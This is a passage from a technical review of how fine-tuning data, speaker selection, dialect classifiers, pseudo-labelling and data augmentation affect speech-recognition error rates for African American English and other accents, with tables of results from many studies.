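In *Accented Speech Recognition Inspired by Human Perception*, Chu, Combs and colleagues (2021) used the MALACH corpus, which has far more speakers. It contains 160 hours of interviews with 682 Holocaust witnesses, whose accents are mainly Central and Eastern European. Chu and colleagues pretrained recognizers on different kinds of transcribed speech, then fine-tuned them on part or all of MALACH.

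| Pretraining | No MALACH speech | 40 hours | 160 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hours of audiobooks | 47.2% | 32.4% | 29.1% |
| 1,000 hours of audiobooks | 30.8% | 29.7% | 27.4% |
| 70 hours of assorted accents | 39.5% | 33.3% | 30.0% |
| None | – | – | 23.9% |

With 100 hours of pretraining, the first 40 hours of testimony lowered the WER by 14.8 points and the next 120 hours by only 3.3. After 1,000 hours of pretraining, adding testimony lowered the WER much less, because there was less error left to remove.

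In the two audiobook rows, the recognizer pretrained on 1,000 hours of audiobooks did better with no MALACH speech than the 100-hour one did after 40 hours of testimony, though not as well as the 100-hour one did after 160. The extra 900 hours of audiobooks therefore helped as much as between 40 and 160 hours of accented interviews. This is the closest any experiment here comes to measuring how many labeled hours pretraining saves at the same error rate, but it compares more pretraining with less rather than with none, and the speakers have second-language accents.

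The recognizer in the bottom row, trained only on the 160 hours of MALACH, beat all the others, which counts against pretraining. But Huang and colleagues found that pretraining helped in every comparison they made, including with 1,856 hours of Singapore English.

Chu and colleagues' fine-tuning method probably explains much of the difference. Their default settings changed most of the network slowly. When they retrained only the middle layers, with more passes through the data, the WER of the 1,000-hour recognizer fell from 27.4% to 25.1%. The recognizer without pretraining also had a different design, with seven layers instead of 17. A better fine-tuning method might have closed the remaining 1.2-point gap, but the result suggests that pretraining does not automatically help once there are 160 hours of labeled speech.

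The advantage of pretraining on accented speech disappeared after fine-tuning. The recognizer trained on 70 hours of assorted accents started out much more accurate than the one trained on 100 hours of audiobooks, but was slightly less accurate after both were fine-tuned on 40 hours of testimony. In work on ten Arabic dialects, Djanibekov and colleagues also found that the benefit of dialect pretraining mostly disappeared after fine-tuning.

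### Forty-five hours of mixed accents and 40 of Patois songs

Aksënova and colleagues avoided forgetting by mixing about 45 hours of accented speech into the ordinary fine-tuning data for a pretrained wav2vec 2.0 model. The word error rate (WER) on accented speech fell from 28.8% to 20.4%, while the WER on short queries to Google stayed at 6.7%. The gap between the two test sets therefore narrowed from 22.1 points to 13.7, or from 330% of the query WER to 204%.

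The accented speech came from several public collections of different dialects and varieties. Aksënova and colleagues give a single figure for all of them, so the gain for AAE speakers could have been larger than the average or zero. They also call the added speech "in-domain", which suggests it resembled the test recordings in more than accent.

Madden, Stone and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Speech Recognition for Jamaican Patois Music Transcription*, went further and fitted a formula. Jamaican Patois is an English-based creole, and much of the island's music is in it. Madden and colleagues collected 42.6 hours of transcribed songs in 30-second clips and fine-tuned four sizes of Whisper on 20, 35 and 40 hours. With the medium size, the WER was 40%, 34% and 30%. Whisper large, without fine-tuning, got 89%. Their formula is

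WER = 158 · M^(−0.255) · D^(−0.269)

where M is the number of parameters and D the number of labeled hours. Doubling the hours multiplies the WER by 2^(−0.269), or 0.83, so it removes 17% of the errors. Halving the WER takes about 13 times as many hours. To get from 30% to 15%, Whisper medium would need more than 500 hours of songs.

Larger models gained more from the same extra hours of speech. Going from 20 to 40 hours removed 11% of the errors for the tiny model, 16% for the base model, 20% for the small one and 25% for the medium one. The formula predicts a 17% reduction for every size, so it may underestimate how much large models gain.

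These exponents are too unreliable to use for AAE. The training hours vary only by a factor of two, and the formula fails near zero hours, where its predicted error rate goes to infinity. Training on 40 hours left at most 2.6 hours for testing. Singing over instruments is also hard to transcribe in any language, so the music must account for some of the 89%.

### Current models and Southern speech

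The newest evidence on AAE is indirect and comes from recordings of the American South. Coats (2026), in *A Fine-tuned ASR Model for Historical American Dialect Recordings*, fine-tuned six sizes of Whisper on interviews that fieldworkers recorded between 1969 and 1983. He trained the models on about 275 hours, 80% of the 344-hour collection, and tested them on other segments of the same collection, on part of CORAAL, and on Southerners reading aloud for Common Voice.

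Whisper-large-v3's word error rate on the Southern interviews fell from 18.5% to 11.8%. On CORAAL it fell from 23.0% to 19.1%, although the model had not been trained on any CORAAL speech. Every other model size also improved on CORAAL, from 1.0 point for the base model to 7.2 points for the medium one. Coats points out that Southern and African American English share some vowel patterns, which may have helped.

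After training on the interviews, large-v3's WER on Common Voice recordings of Southerners reading aloud rose from 5.1% to 6.5%, and only the tiny model improved. These speakers are from the same region as the interviewees, so the increase looks like forgetting of a speaking style, in this case read speech, as with the Singaporean names.

Some of the improvement on interviews comes from a change in transcription style rather than better recognition. In one of Coats's examples, the original Whisper omitted "um" and changed "Mm-kay" to "Okay". In another, it changed "that's about all I growed" to "that's about all I grew". The fine-tuned version kept the speakers' wording in both. The reference transcripts include fillers, as CORAAL's do, so a model can lower its WER on both collections by learning to write "um".

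That is an improvement for a linguist but may be a nuisance for someone dictating a message. The "grew" example also shows a risk in using machine drafts to speed up transcription, because a tired annotator may leave the standard form in place.

Li and colleagues may have run into the same problem when their fine-tuned Whisper improved on CORAAL but failed on the Princeville documentary. They trained only the part of Whisper that produces text and froze the part that processes sound. They also split CORAAL by utterance, so the same people could appear in both the training and test sets. Both choices favor learning CORAAL's wording and transcription conventions over the sounds of the dialect.

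### The results side by side

| Test speech | Labeled speech added | Starting model | WER before | WER after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAE interviews (Huang and colleagues) | 88.6 hours | QuartzNet | 50.9% | 25.1% |
| Singapore English, read (Huang and colleagues) | 1,856 hours | QuartzNet | 22.5% | 10.0% |
| One Australian speaker (San and colleagues) | 39 seconds | wav2vec 2.0 | 36.3% | 19.1% |
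| One Australian speaker (San and colleagues) | 65 minutes | wav2vec 2.0 | 36.3% | 10.1% |
| European accents, testimony (Chu and colleagues) | 40 hours | Kaldi, 1,000 hours of audiobooks | 30.8% | 29.7% |
| European accents, testimony (Chu and colleagues) | 160 hours | Kaldi, 1,000 hours of audiobooks | 30.8% | 27.4% |
| Mixed accents (Aksënova and colleagues) | about 45 hours | wav2vec 2.0 | 28.8% | 20.4% |
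| Patois songs (Madden and colleagues) | 40 hours | Whisper medium | 89% (Whisper large) | 30% |
| AAE interviews (Coats) | about 275 hours, Southern | Whisper large-v3 | 23.0% | 19.1% |

The number of hours is a poor guide to how much recognition improves. Training on 39 seconds of speech removed 47% of the errors for Barker, while training on 160 hours removed 11% for the Holocaust witnesses. Similarity between the training and test speech seems to matter at least as much as the number of hours. Barker's training and test recordings matched in every respect. Training on 88.6 hours of CORAAL removed about half the errors for new speakers from the same collection, while training on 275 hours of a related dialect removed 17% of the errors on CORAAL.

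A figure such as "40 hours is enough" therefore means little unless the reader knows who the test speakers were and how the researchers recorded them. Of the AAE tests covered here, only Li's test on the Princeville documentary uses speakers from outside CORAAL.

### More speakers or more speech from each

A fixed budget can pay for long recordings of a few people or short recordings of many. *Effects of Speaker Count, Duration, and Accent Diversity on Zero-Shot Accent Robustness* (Yong, Pratap and colleagues, 2025) compares these options by fine-tuning a multilingual pretrained model with 300 million parameters on recordings of American audiobook readers, then testing it on six second-language accents absent from the fine-tuning data. The paper reports character error rates, which count wrong letters instead of wrong words.

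| Speakers | Speech from each | Total | Character error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60 minutes | 5 hours | 17.3% |
| 10 | 30 minutes | 5 hours | 15.9% |
| 15 | 20 minutes | 5 hours | 15.7% |

Most of the gain came from the first few additional speakers. Using more speakers also worked better in tests on regional accents of Spanish and Mandarin. Yong and colleagues trained the model on up to 40 hours of speech from a single American reader. As the hours increased, recognition of other Americans kept improving, but the error rate on second-language accents stayed at about 20%.

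Adding more accents made little difference. When Yong and colleagues replaced up to four of 20 American readers with Irish, British, Canadian or New Zealand ones, errors fell slightly at first and then rose again. But none of the added accents was close to those in the test, so recordings of AAE speakers could still reduce errors on AAE speech.

The experiment concerns accents absent from the training data, while a developer collecting AAE wants a model to recognize new speakers of a dialect it was trained on. For accents in the training data, Yong and colleagues advise collecting as much speech as possible from each person while keeping the speakers varied. The number of speakers probably still matters for AAE, because the dialect is not uniform.

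Hours of labeled speech from Rochester or Washington may help less in a town like Princeville than the same number of hours recorded nearby. Li and colleagues have some evidence of this from text alone. They trained small language models on the transcripts from each CORAAL location and measured how well these predicted the next letter in the transcripts from the others. Perplexity, which is roughly the number of letters the model is choosing between, was 7.0 to 7.9 for Rochester and 9.0 to 13.8 for Princeville. The Princeville transcripts were the hardest to predict for nearly every model, and cassette noise can't be the reason because the models used no audio.

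Going by the totals in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, CORAAL has about 43 minutes of audio per primary speaker, including the interviewer's questions. If the results for unseen accents also hold for AAE, a team with money for 40 more hours would do better to record 120 new people for 20 minutes each than 40 people for an hour each. But recruiting more people also costs money, and nobody has tested this trade-off on AAE.

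### Separate models for each dialect

Keeping mainstream speech in the training data preserves accuracy for mainstream speakers, but an early study found that it made recognition worse for AAE speakers. In *Dialect-Specific Models for Automatic Speech Recognition of African American Vernacular English*, Dorn (2019) trained Mozilla's DeepSpeech, without pretraining, on CORAAL interviews from Washington. She treated the 36 interviewees as AAE speakers and the six interviewers as speakers of standard English. Her utterances averaged four seconds, which puts the AAE training set at roughly 18 hours and the standard English set at roughly 7.

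| Training data | WER, AAE | WER, standard |
|---|---|---|
| AAE only | 93.6% | 104.9% |
| Standard only | 118.9% | 104.1% |
| Both | 115.1% | 112.5% |

The AAE-only model did better than the combined model on standard speech as well as on AAE, although its training data included no standard speech. Dorn suggests that a single model has to learn conflicting sound patterns and that the more common pattern dominates, but a conflict between dialects can't explain this result. The combined model probably had another problem, such as too little training.

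All the models also got nearly every word wrong, so the differences between them are weak evidence about how to train a usable one. The AAE model, for example, transcribed "you know take care of hisself" as "you know tay car sef". The models did this badly even though the same speakers appeared in training and testing, which should have made the task easier.

Larger experiments favor a shared approach over separate dialect models. *Multi-dialect acoustic modeling using phone mapping and online i-vectors*, from Amazon, reports that with 40,000 hours covering four dialects of English, a shared approach made about 10% fewer errors on average. In Huang's experiments, adding mainstream speech to the fine-tuning data raised the error rate for CORAAL speakers by 0.8 points and slightly lowered it for Singaporeans. Separate models, like Bhatia's adapters, also require the software to pick the right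 one for each speaker.

### Six hundred hours from 32 states

A larger collection of AAE now exists. In September 2023, Google and Howard University, a historically Black university in Washington, announced a joint project called Elevate Black Voices (Heldreth, 2023). Black America Web reported in June 2025 that the team had gathered 600 hours of speech from participants in 32 states, nearly four times the size of CORAAL, which covers only a handful of places.

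The researchers held events in several cities, where Black panelists discussed technology and culture with local people, and then invited attendees to record themselves over three weeks. According to Howard University, natural AAE is scarce in existing speech data because Black users have learned to change their voices when they talk to software. Recruiting through community events may reduce that habit but probably doesn't remove it.

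Howard owns the data and at first offered it only to researchers and institutions within historically Black colleges and universities, but said it would consider wider access later. Google may use it to improve its own products. The announcement doesn't include error rates or the amount of audio that has been transcribed. If enough has been, a team with access could fine-tune copies of the same pretrained model on 1, 10, 100 and 500 hours, train matching models from scratch, and test them all on CORAAL, which would have different speakers and microphones from the training data.

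## Finding dialect speech in unlabeled recordings

Companies that run voice assistants probably already hold more AAE speech than Howard has collected, but those recordings aren't labeled as AAE. If software could find and transcribe them, a developer could train on AAE without paying anyone to transcribe it. In *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English with Audio Classification*, Garg, Huo and colleagues (2023) tried this with spoken search queries at Google.

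### Sorting queries by dialect

The AAE recordings available for research, in CORAAL, are long interviews, so they didn't suit a product that handles short requests spoken to a phone. Garg and colleagues therefore trained a dialect classifier on the interviews and used it to pick out AAE queries.

They started with a 600-million-parameter model pretrained on YouTube audio in many languages and added a small network that outputs a score between 0 and 1. The AAE examples were about 20 hours of CORAAL and 23 hours of YouTube audio. The examples of other English were 18 hours of YouTube audio and American recordings from Common Voice. They cut the long recordings into pieces of 5 to 20 seconds, closer to the length of a query. This step requires no transcripts, only a label for whether each piece is AAE.

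Such a classifier can easily learn to detect something other than dialect. CORAAL speakers are in conversation and Common Voice speakers read aloud, so speaking style or microphone alone could separate them. He and Beigi (2026), in *Revisiting Accent Classification with DistilHuBERT*, reproduced a public classifier of second-language accents that was 99.76% accurate on its own collection but 44.52% accurate on others. The same people appeared in its training and test recordings. With new speakers from the same collection, accuracy was about 81%. The Google team used YouTube audio for both groups, which should make its classifier less likely to rely on recording differences.

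Garg and colleagues then took queries from parts of the South where AAE is common and from the 70 largest US metropolitan areas, and kept those that scored at least 0.7. This gave them 2.8 million southern queries and 5.6 million city queries, together 1.8% of Google's untranscribed training queries.

A larger recognizer, called the teacher, then transcribed the 8.4 million queries. It has 600 million parameters and processes each query in full before producing text. The researchers used its transcripts to fine-tune the recognizer they wanted to improve, which has 120 million parameters and has to transcribe while the person is still speaking.

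### Half an error per hundred words

For testing, people transcribed a separate set of queries. The AAE queries had high classifier scores. The MAE queries had scores below 0.4 and, in the main test, came from regions where MAE is prevalent.

| Test speech | Queries added in fine-tuning | WER, AAE | WER, MAE | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main test (southern AAE) | None | 6.5% | 5.2% | 25.0% |
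| Main test | All 8.4 million | 6.0% | 5.2% | 15.4% |
| Main test | Southern only | 6.1% | 5.5% | 10.9% |
| Main test | City only | 6.3% | 5.4% | 16.7% |
| City test | None | 6.6% | 4.3% | 53.5% |
| City test | All 8.4 million | 6.4% | 4.4% | 45.4% |
| City test | Southern only | 6.4% | 4.5% | 42.2% |

On the main test, fine-tuning on all the queries lowered the AAE error rate from 6.5% to 6.0% and left the MAE rate at 5.2%. This narrowed the absolute gap from 1.3 points to 0.8, but the improvement for AAE speakers was small, at one fewer error per 200 words.

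Fine-tuning on southern queries alone gave the smallest gap, 10.9%, but both groups had higher error rates than with all the queries. If the MAE error rate had stayed at 5.2%, the gap would have been 17%.

Garg and colleagues argue that location matters, citing the fact that the southern queries helped more than the city queries despite being about half as numerous. They did help more on the main test, but the AAE speakers in that test were also southern. On the city test, the AAE error rate was 6.4% with either set, so the advantage of the southern queries may be limited to southern speakers.

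The city test is also less encouraging overall. The AAE error rate fell by only 0.2 points, and the gap between AAE and MAE narrowed from 53.5% to 45.4% partly because the MAE error rate rose slightly.

The researchers also compared two- and three-word phrases that occurred in both AAE and MAE queries, much as Koenecke's team had done. On these phrases, the AAE error rate fell from 2.1% to 1.8%, while the rate for other speakers rose from 1.2% to 1.3%. The relative gap fell from 75% to 38.5%, but it would have fallen only to 50% if the rate for other speakers had not risen. Since the phrases were the same, the improvement for AAE speakers probably reflects better recognition of their pronunciation. In one query, the original model wrote "cough" for "car", and the fine-tuned model transcribed the word correctly.

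### Speakers the classifier misses

The same classifier chose the training and test queries. An AAE speaker with a low classifier score therefore doesn't count toward the AAE results and may count as an MAE speaker. Garg and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest testing on speech that the classifier did not select.

It is unclear how many speakers the classifier misses. On 100 queries with verified dialect labels, it found 94.7% of the AAE ones. On another 200 verified queries, it found 37.1%, and on the full labeled set, it found 30.6%. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

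Missing two thirds of the AAE queries would do little harm in training, because Google has so many queries to choose from and most of those the classifier selects are AAE. It matters more in testing, because the results might describe only the speakers who sound most like the classifier's examples. AAE speakers from other regions, or with fewer AAE features, might gain less.

A graded measure of dialect would avoid dividing speakers into two groups. In *Automatic Dialect Density Estimation for African American English*, Johnson, Everson and colleagues (2022) trained a model to predict the percentage of words in an utterance that have AAE features. Researchers could use such predictions to report error rates by dialect density.

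A classifier can't find dialect speech in recordings if speakers avoided using the dialect. Heldreth wrote in 2023 that dialect classifiers had helped Google find African American English, but the product data still contained too little of it.

### ZIP codes and voice clusters at Amazon

Another approach is to look for the speakers a recognizer transcribes least accurately, whatever their dialect. Dheram, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Fairness in Speech Recognition*, compared two ways of doing this with recordings from Amazon's voice assistant.

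The first method used ZIP codes in which at least 75% of residents belonged to one census category. The researchers chose the category whose transcripts had the lowest confidence scores from the recognizer, but they don't name it. These 431 ZIP codes held 0.8% of the overall population, and the word error rate there was 41.7% higher than elsewhere.

The second method used no demographic data. A speaker-recognition model turned each person's voice into a vector, and a clustering program sorted the vectors into 50 clusters of similar voices. The 10% of clusters with the lowest confidence contained 10% of the population, and their WER was 65% higher than everyone else's. This method finds more badly served people, but Dheram and colleagues did not analyze who they were. The clusters could include AAE speakers, children or people with poor microphones.

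The researchers then tried to reduce the gap for the ZIP-code group, using a different recognizer:

| Change in training | Errors in the 431 ZIP codes | Errors elsewhere | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 56.3% |
| More teacher-transcribed speech from those ZIP codes | 5% fewer | 1.6% more | 46.2% |
| Group membership as an extra input | 10% fewer | 1.6% more | 38.5% |
| Both | 9% fewer | 1.6% more | 40.0% |

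The additional speech raised the group's share of the training data from 0.8% to 9%. Giving the recognizer an input that indicates whether a recording came from one of the ZIP codes worked better and required no new recordings, but the software then needs the user's location.

Combining the two did not help further, possibly because location is a poor guide to how people speak. A classifier that Dheram and colleagues trained to recognize the group by sound assigned only 40% of the added recordings to the group. For this reason, the Google team combined location with a dialect classifier.

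Human transcripts were also less reliable for the ZIP-code group. When three people transcribed the same recording, all three disagreed 26.2% of the time for this group and 16.9% for everyone else. Some of the measured gap may therefore come from mistakes in the reference transcripts.

### How much does the selection add?

Neither the Google nor the Amazon experiment compared the selected speech with an equal amount of randomly chosen speech, so some of the improvement could have come from the extra training alone. Kim, Lu and colleagues made this comparison for Indian English in *Clustering and Mining Accented Speech for Inclusive and Fair Speech Recognition* (2024).

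The first step was to build an accent classifier from Common Voice recordings. Its accuracy, averaged over the accents, was 32.2% without pretraining and 72.4% when training started from a YouTube speech recognizer. Group DRO, a training method that gives more weight to the worst-served group, made accuracy more even across accents.

They then fine-tuned a LibriSpeech-trained recognizer on similar amounts of YouTube speech chosen in different ways. These recordings already had transcripts, so the experiment tests selection without pseudo-labels. The WER on Indian English fell from 36.8% to 15.2% after fine-tuning on random YouTube speech, and to 13.7% after fine-tuning on speech the classifier had selected as Indian. Selection therefore accounted for only 1.5 points of the 23-point improvement, and removed about 10% of the errors that remained after random fine-tuning. The WER for US speakers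 was similar in all the fine-tuned versions, so selection also narrowed the gap between Indian and US speakers.

Kim and colleagues also tested a classifier that had never been trained on Indian English. They grouped its output vectors into clusters and selected speech from the cluster that matched Indian speakers. This gave a WER of 14.4% and about half the benefit of the full classifier. A developer could use the same method to look for speech in a dialect with few labeled examples, but would still need some recordings of that dialect to identify the right cluster.

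### When the teacher gets it wrong

A recognizer trained on pseudo-labels can learn the teacher's mistakes. Garg and colleagues don't report the teacher's error rate on AAE, so the quality of their 8.4 million transcripts is unknown. Mistakes learned from the teacher may be why self-training did not help Princeville speakers in the experiment by Aksënova's team.

*Pseudo2Real* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2025) traced such an error in African-accented English. The teacher had transcribed "survived" as "as a vif" in a training recording, and the model trained on its transcripts later transcribed "if the child survives" as "if the child is a vice". Removing transcripts in which the teacher had low confidence hardly helped, and with the small version of Whisper it raised the average WER from 47.2% to 48.8%. This filter can miss errors that the teacher makes consistently, because the teacher can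 have high confidence in them.

Lin and colleagues instead estimated the effect of the teacher's mistakes from accents that did have human transcripts. They fine-tuned one copy of Whisper on the human transcripts and another on the teacher's transcripts of the same recordings. They then added the difference between the two sets of weights to a model trained on pseudo-labels for other accents:

θ_corrected = θ_pseudo + λ · (θ_human − θ_teacher)

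Each θ stands for all the weights of one model, and λ sets the strength of the correction. Averaged over ten accents, the WER of Whisper small was 54.9% before fine-tuning, 47.2% with pseudo-labels and 45.0% with the correction. Fine-tuning on human transcripts of the target accents gave 41.0%, so the correction closed about a third of the gap between pseudo-labels and human transcripts. For Whisper tiny, the correction lowered the WER from 89.3% to 57.7%.

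The pseudo-labels contributed less than these figures suggest. Whisper small reached 48.6% after fine-tuning on human transcripts of the other accents, without any speech from the target accent. For AAE, CORAAL could supply the human transcripts for the correction, but the teacher may make different errors on its interviews than on voice queries.

Better filtering is another option. Lei, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Consistency-Guided Reference-Free Data Selection for ASR Accent Adaptation*, found that training on pseudo-labels for 30,000 recordings of Indian English doubled one recognizer's WER, from 14.9% to 30.1%. With a wav2vec 2.0 system, the WER rose only from 12.0% to 12.5%.

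The filter produces up to 28 transcripts of each recording by slightly changing the sound or the recognizer's weights. One program estimates each transcript's WER, and another measures how well its meaning matches the audio. The filter keeps a recording only if one of the new transcripts scores clearly better than the original. With 1,519 recordings chosen this way, the wav2vec 2.0 system reached a WER of 10.9%, close to the 10.5% it reached with human transcripts of all 30,000 recordings.

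This is a large saving in transcription, but the training and test recordings came from the same collection of professional readings. Lei and colleagues also tried to improve recognition of second-language speakers by training on a different collection, whose recordings were a poor match for the test speakers. The filtered pseudo-labels left the wav2vec 2.0 system's WER at about 15.3%, while human transcripts of 30,000 recordings raised it to 16.4%.

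A more common filter keeps the transcripts that a language model scores as most fluent. In the first test, the weaker recognizer had a WER of 15.4% with this filter and 12.7% with the new method at the same cutoff. This filter could be especially harmful for AAE, because a language model trained mostly on standard text may score "he's nice" higher than a correct "he nice".

### Inferring race from a voice

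Since most AAE speakers are Black, a classifier that detects AAE also indirectly predicts race. Garg and colleagues used anonymized queries but don't discuss whether users should have a say in being classified this way.

In *Improving Fairness and Robustness in End-to-End Speech Recognition through Unsupervised Clustering*, Veliche and Fung (2023) report that Meta's stricter rules did not allow them to use ZIP codes or compute voice vectors from voice-assistant recordings. Instead, they divided 22,000 hours of public Facebook videos into 50 clusters of similar voices and gave the recognizer each recording's cluster number during training. When someone uses the software, the recognizer receives the label "unknown", so it doesn't need to classify that person's voice.

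Errors fell for every ethnic group, but the gap did not narrow. The WER fell from 8.65% to 8.31% for Black speakers and from 6.15% to 5.79% for white speakers, so the absolute gap stayed at 2.5 points and the relative gap rose from 41% to 44%. The Google and Amazon methods did narrow the gap, but they directed training toward a particular group, which requires a way to identify its members.

People can also volunteer their speech. Cunningham, Adjagbodjou and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers*, reviewed 44 papers and found that community consent remains underdeveloped in work on AAE. They cite the Howard project as an example of community-centered collection. The project's recordings would make a better test of Google's method, because the project did not use a classifier to identify AAE speakers.

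## Adding synthetic and altered speech

Developers who can't find enough dialect speech can make more by altering recordings they already have or generating new ones, which researchers call data augmentation. This needs little or no extra transcription because the developer already has the text.

The simplest methods alter the sound of a real recording. Patel and Scharenborg (2023), in *Using Data Augmentations and VTLN to Reduce Bias*, tried two of them on Dutch, neither of which adds dialect features. Speed perturbation plays a recording faster or slower, which also shifts its frequencies, so speech sped up by 10% sounds higher too. SpecAugment works on the spectrogram, a chart of the sound's energy at each frequency over time. It stretches or squeezes parts of the recording, and it blanks out short spans of time and bands of frequencies so that the recognizer has to learn to work with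 incomplete information.

Voice conversion changes who seems to be speaking but keeps the words. According to the survey by Lin and colleagues, ordinary voice conversion also keeps the accent. It can therefore add voices to a small AAE collection, but it can't turn MAE into AAE. A variant called accent conversion changes the pronunciation as well.

Text-to-speech can add new sentences because it turns any written text into audio, and it is the only one of these methods that can add AAE grammar. Aksënova and colleagues point out that voice conversion alone can't change a speaker's choice of words or syntax. Changing an audiobook reader's voice or accent won't turn "he is nice" into "he nice". A text-to-speech program could say "he nice", but only from text written in AAE. None of the experiments below is known to have used such text. They mostly test pronunciation, not missing verbs like the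 ones Mojarad and Tang studied.

### Shifting children's vowels

For the UCLA dissertation *Towards Inclusive Low-Resource Speech Technologies*, Johnson (2024) altered recordings of Californian children to improve a recognizer's accuracy on the speech of children from the Atlanta area. The Atlanta recordings mix AAE with Southern English, and Johnson gives no separate error rates for AAE in this experiment.

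His method, LPC Augment, relies on the fact that the throat and mouth act as a filter. They strengthen certain frequencies, called formants, and vowels differ mainly in where their formants lie. Linear predictive coding (LPC) separates this filter from the underlying sound of the voice by predicting each sample of the sound wave from the P samples before it:

s[n] = a₁·s[n−1] + a₂·s[n−2] + … + a_P·s[n−P] + e[n]

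The coefficients a₁ to a_P describe the filter, and the remainder e[n] is the underlying sound. The coefficients define a polynomial whose complex roots correspond to the formants, and each root's angle sets that formant's frequency. LPC Augment multiplies each angle by a random factor between 0.8 and 1.2, rebuilds the filter and passes the underlying sound through it. For example, one formant may move up by 15% while another moves down by 5%. The shifts are random, so they don't imitate any particular dialect.

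Johnson had about 3.5 hours of training speech from each region, all single words from a standard pronunciation test. He used a Transformer and an older hybrid design, which started from a model trained on 100 hours of LibriSpeech. The augmented rows below combine LPC Augment with SpecAugment.

| Recognizer | Training speech | Augmented | WER, California | WER, Georgia | Absolute gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
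| Transformer | California | No | 18.3% | 70.0% | 51.7 points |
| Transformer | California | Yes | 18.6% | 59.8% | 41.2 points |
| Hybrid | California | No | 16.4% | 76.3% | 59.9 points |
| Hybrid | California | Yes | 13.3% | 75.0% | 61.7 points |
| Transformer | Both | No | 26.1% | 21.2% | −4.9 points |
| Transformer | Both | Yes | 18.9% | 13.3% | −5.6 points |
| Hybrid | Both | No | 16.9% | 37.8% | 20.9 points |
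| Hybrid | Both | Yes | 13.8% | 35.3% | 21.5 points |

When the Transformer was trained only on Californian speech, augmentation cut its errors on Georgian children's speech by 15% and narrowed the gap by about 10 points. Adding 3.5 hours of real Georgian speech helped far more, lowering the WER from 70.0% to 21.2%.

With the hybrid recognizer, augmentation widened the gap. It removed 19% of the errors for children from California but less than 2% for children from Georgia, so the relative gap rose from 365% to 464%. Johnson suggests that the LibriSpeech training may have favored the Californian children, whose English is closer to that of the audiobooks. The two recognizers also differ in design, so the experiment can't confirm this.

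Any benefit from the formant shifts probably did not come from imitating dialect. Used alone with the Transformer, LPC Augment gave a WER of 62.7% on Georgian speech, and SpecAugment, which is unrelated to dialect, gave 62.8%. Dialect alone is also unlikely to cause a 50-point gap on single words, so some of the gap probably comes from differences between the two sets of recordings.

### Converting American speech into other accents

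In *Synthetic Cross-accent Data Augmentation for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2023), Klumpp, Chitkara and colleagues at Meta converted American audiobook recordings into seven accents, including Arabic, Hindi and Mandarin, with 53 hours for each. Their program keeps the narrator's voice and rhythm but regenerates the pronunciation from the letters and a code for the accent.

One recognizer was trained from scratch on 960 labeled hours of LibriSpeech. The other was a HuBERT model pretrained on the same audio without transcripts and fine-tuned on 100 labeled hours. Converted speech made up 20% of the augmented training data for both, and the test speakers were real.

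| Recognizer | Converted accents | LibriSpeech "clean" | Arabic | Hindi | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | None | 4.1% | 24.7% | 23.5% | 33.9% |
| From scratch | All seven | 3.8% | 23.4% | 22.4% | 32.2% |
| Pretrained | None | 9.8% | 26.9% | 26.9% | 34.2% |
| Pretrained | All seven | 9.8% | 29.4% | 28.0% | 37.3% |

Klumpp and colleagues did not calculate a gap, but it can be calculated from their figures. For the recognizer trained from scratch, the absolute gap averaged over the three accents was 23.3 points without the converted speech and 22.2 with it. The relative gap rose from 568% to 584% because the American readers benefited slightly more, proportionally. For the pretrained recognizer, adding the converted speech increased the absolute gap from 19.5 points to 21.8, entirely because recognition of the accents got worse.

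The researchers suspect that HuBERT's performance suffered because its pretraining data included no accented or synthetic speech. HuBERT was also trained on far less labeled speech than the other recognizer, which could matter as much. Neither recognizer improved by more than 0.3 points on a separate collection of European accents, so there was little evidence that either had become better at handling unfamiliar accents in general.

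Ordinary voice conversion seems to help only when labeled speech is extremely scarce. In *Voice Conversion Can Improve ASR in Very Low-Resource Settings*, Baas and Kamper (2021) fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 on small amounts of LibriSpeech and added an equal amount of converted speech. With ten minutes of labeled speech, the word error rate fell from 47.7% to 43.8%. With one hour, it rose from 30.4% to 32.7%, and with ten hours it hardly changed. They suspect that the larger sets already had enough different voices and that the conversion made words harder to understand. Adding a language model removed most of the benefit at ten minutes. The test included no dialect speakers, so it did not measure dialect errors or the error gap.

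### From 58 real hours to 250 synthetic ones

In *Improving Accented Speech Recognition using Data Augmentation based on Unsupervised Text-to-Speech Synthesis*, Do, Imai and colleagues (2024) used text-to-speech to avoid transcribing accented speech by hand. They started with a wav2vec 2.0 model pretrained on more than 60,000 hours of audio in various accents and fine-tuned it on LibriSpeech. This recognizer transcribed 58 hours of people reading aloud, 27 hours from second-language speakers and 31 from people across Britain and Ireland. About 10% of the words in these transcripts (pseudo-labels) were wrong.

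Next, the researchers trained a text-to-speech program on the 58 hours of speech and its pseudo-labels. The program read 120,000 sentences in the voices of the 144 accented speakers, producing 250 hours of synthetic speech. The sentences came from the transcripts of other collections, such as TED talks, so the text was ordinary English. The researchers then fine-tuned the pretrained model again on LibriSpeech plus the synthetic speech.

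They tested it on the Edinburgh corpus of international accents, a set of video calls between friends that covers more than 40 accents. The development set has 14 hours of speech and the test set has 15.

| Speech added to 960 hours of LibriSpeech | Hours added | WER, development | WER, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 32.8% | 35.1% |
| Real accented, pseudo-labels | 58 | 32.4% | 34.6% |
| Real accented, human transcripts | 58 | 31.1% | 33.4% |
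| Synthetic, audiobook voices | 250 | 31.4% | 33.8% |
| Synthetic, accented voices, from pseudo-labels | 250 | 31.0% | 33.2% |
| Synthetic, accented voices, from human transcripts | 250 | 30.8% | 33.0% |
| Real accented and both synthetic sets, pseudo-labels | 558 | 30.8% | 33.2% |
| Real accented and both synthetic sets, human transcripts | 558 | 30.4% | 32.7% |

Synthetic speech made without any human transcripts of accented speech gave a word error rate of 33.2%, slightly better than the 33.4% from 58 hours of real accented speech with human transcripts. The synthetic speech therefore saved the cost of transcribing those 58 hours. Both kinds of speech helped only a little, though, and the recognizer still got about a third of the words wrong.

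The pseudo-labels also lowered the test WER more when used to train the text-to-speech program (1.9 points) than when used to train the recognizer directly (0.5 points). This may be partly because the transcript of a synthetic recording is the sentence the program was given to read, so an error in the pseudo-labels can distort the sound but not the transcript. The synthetic set was also four times as large.

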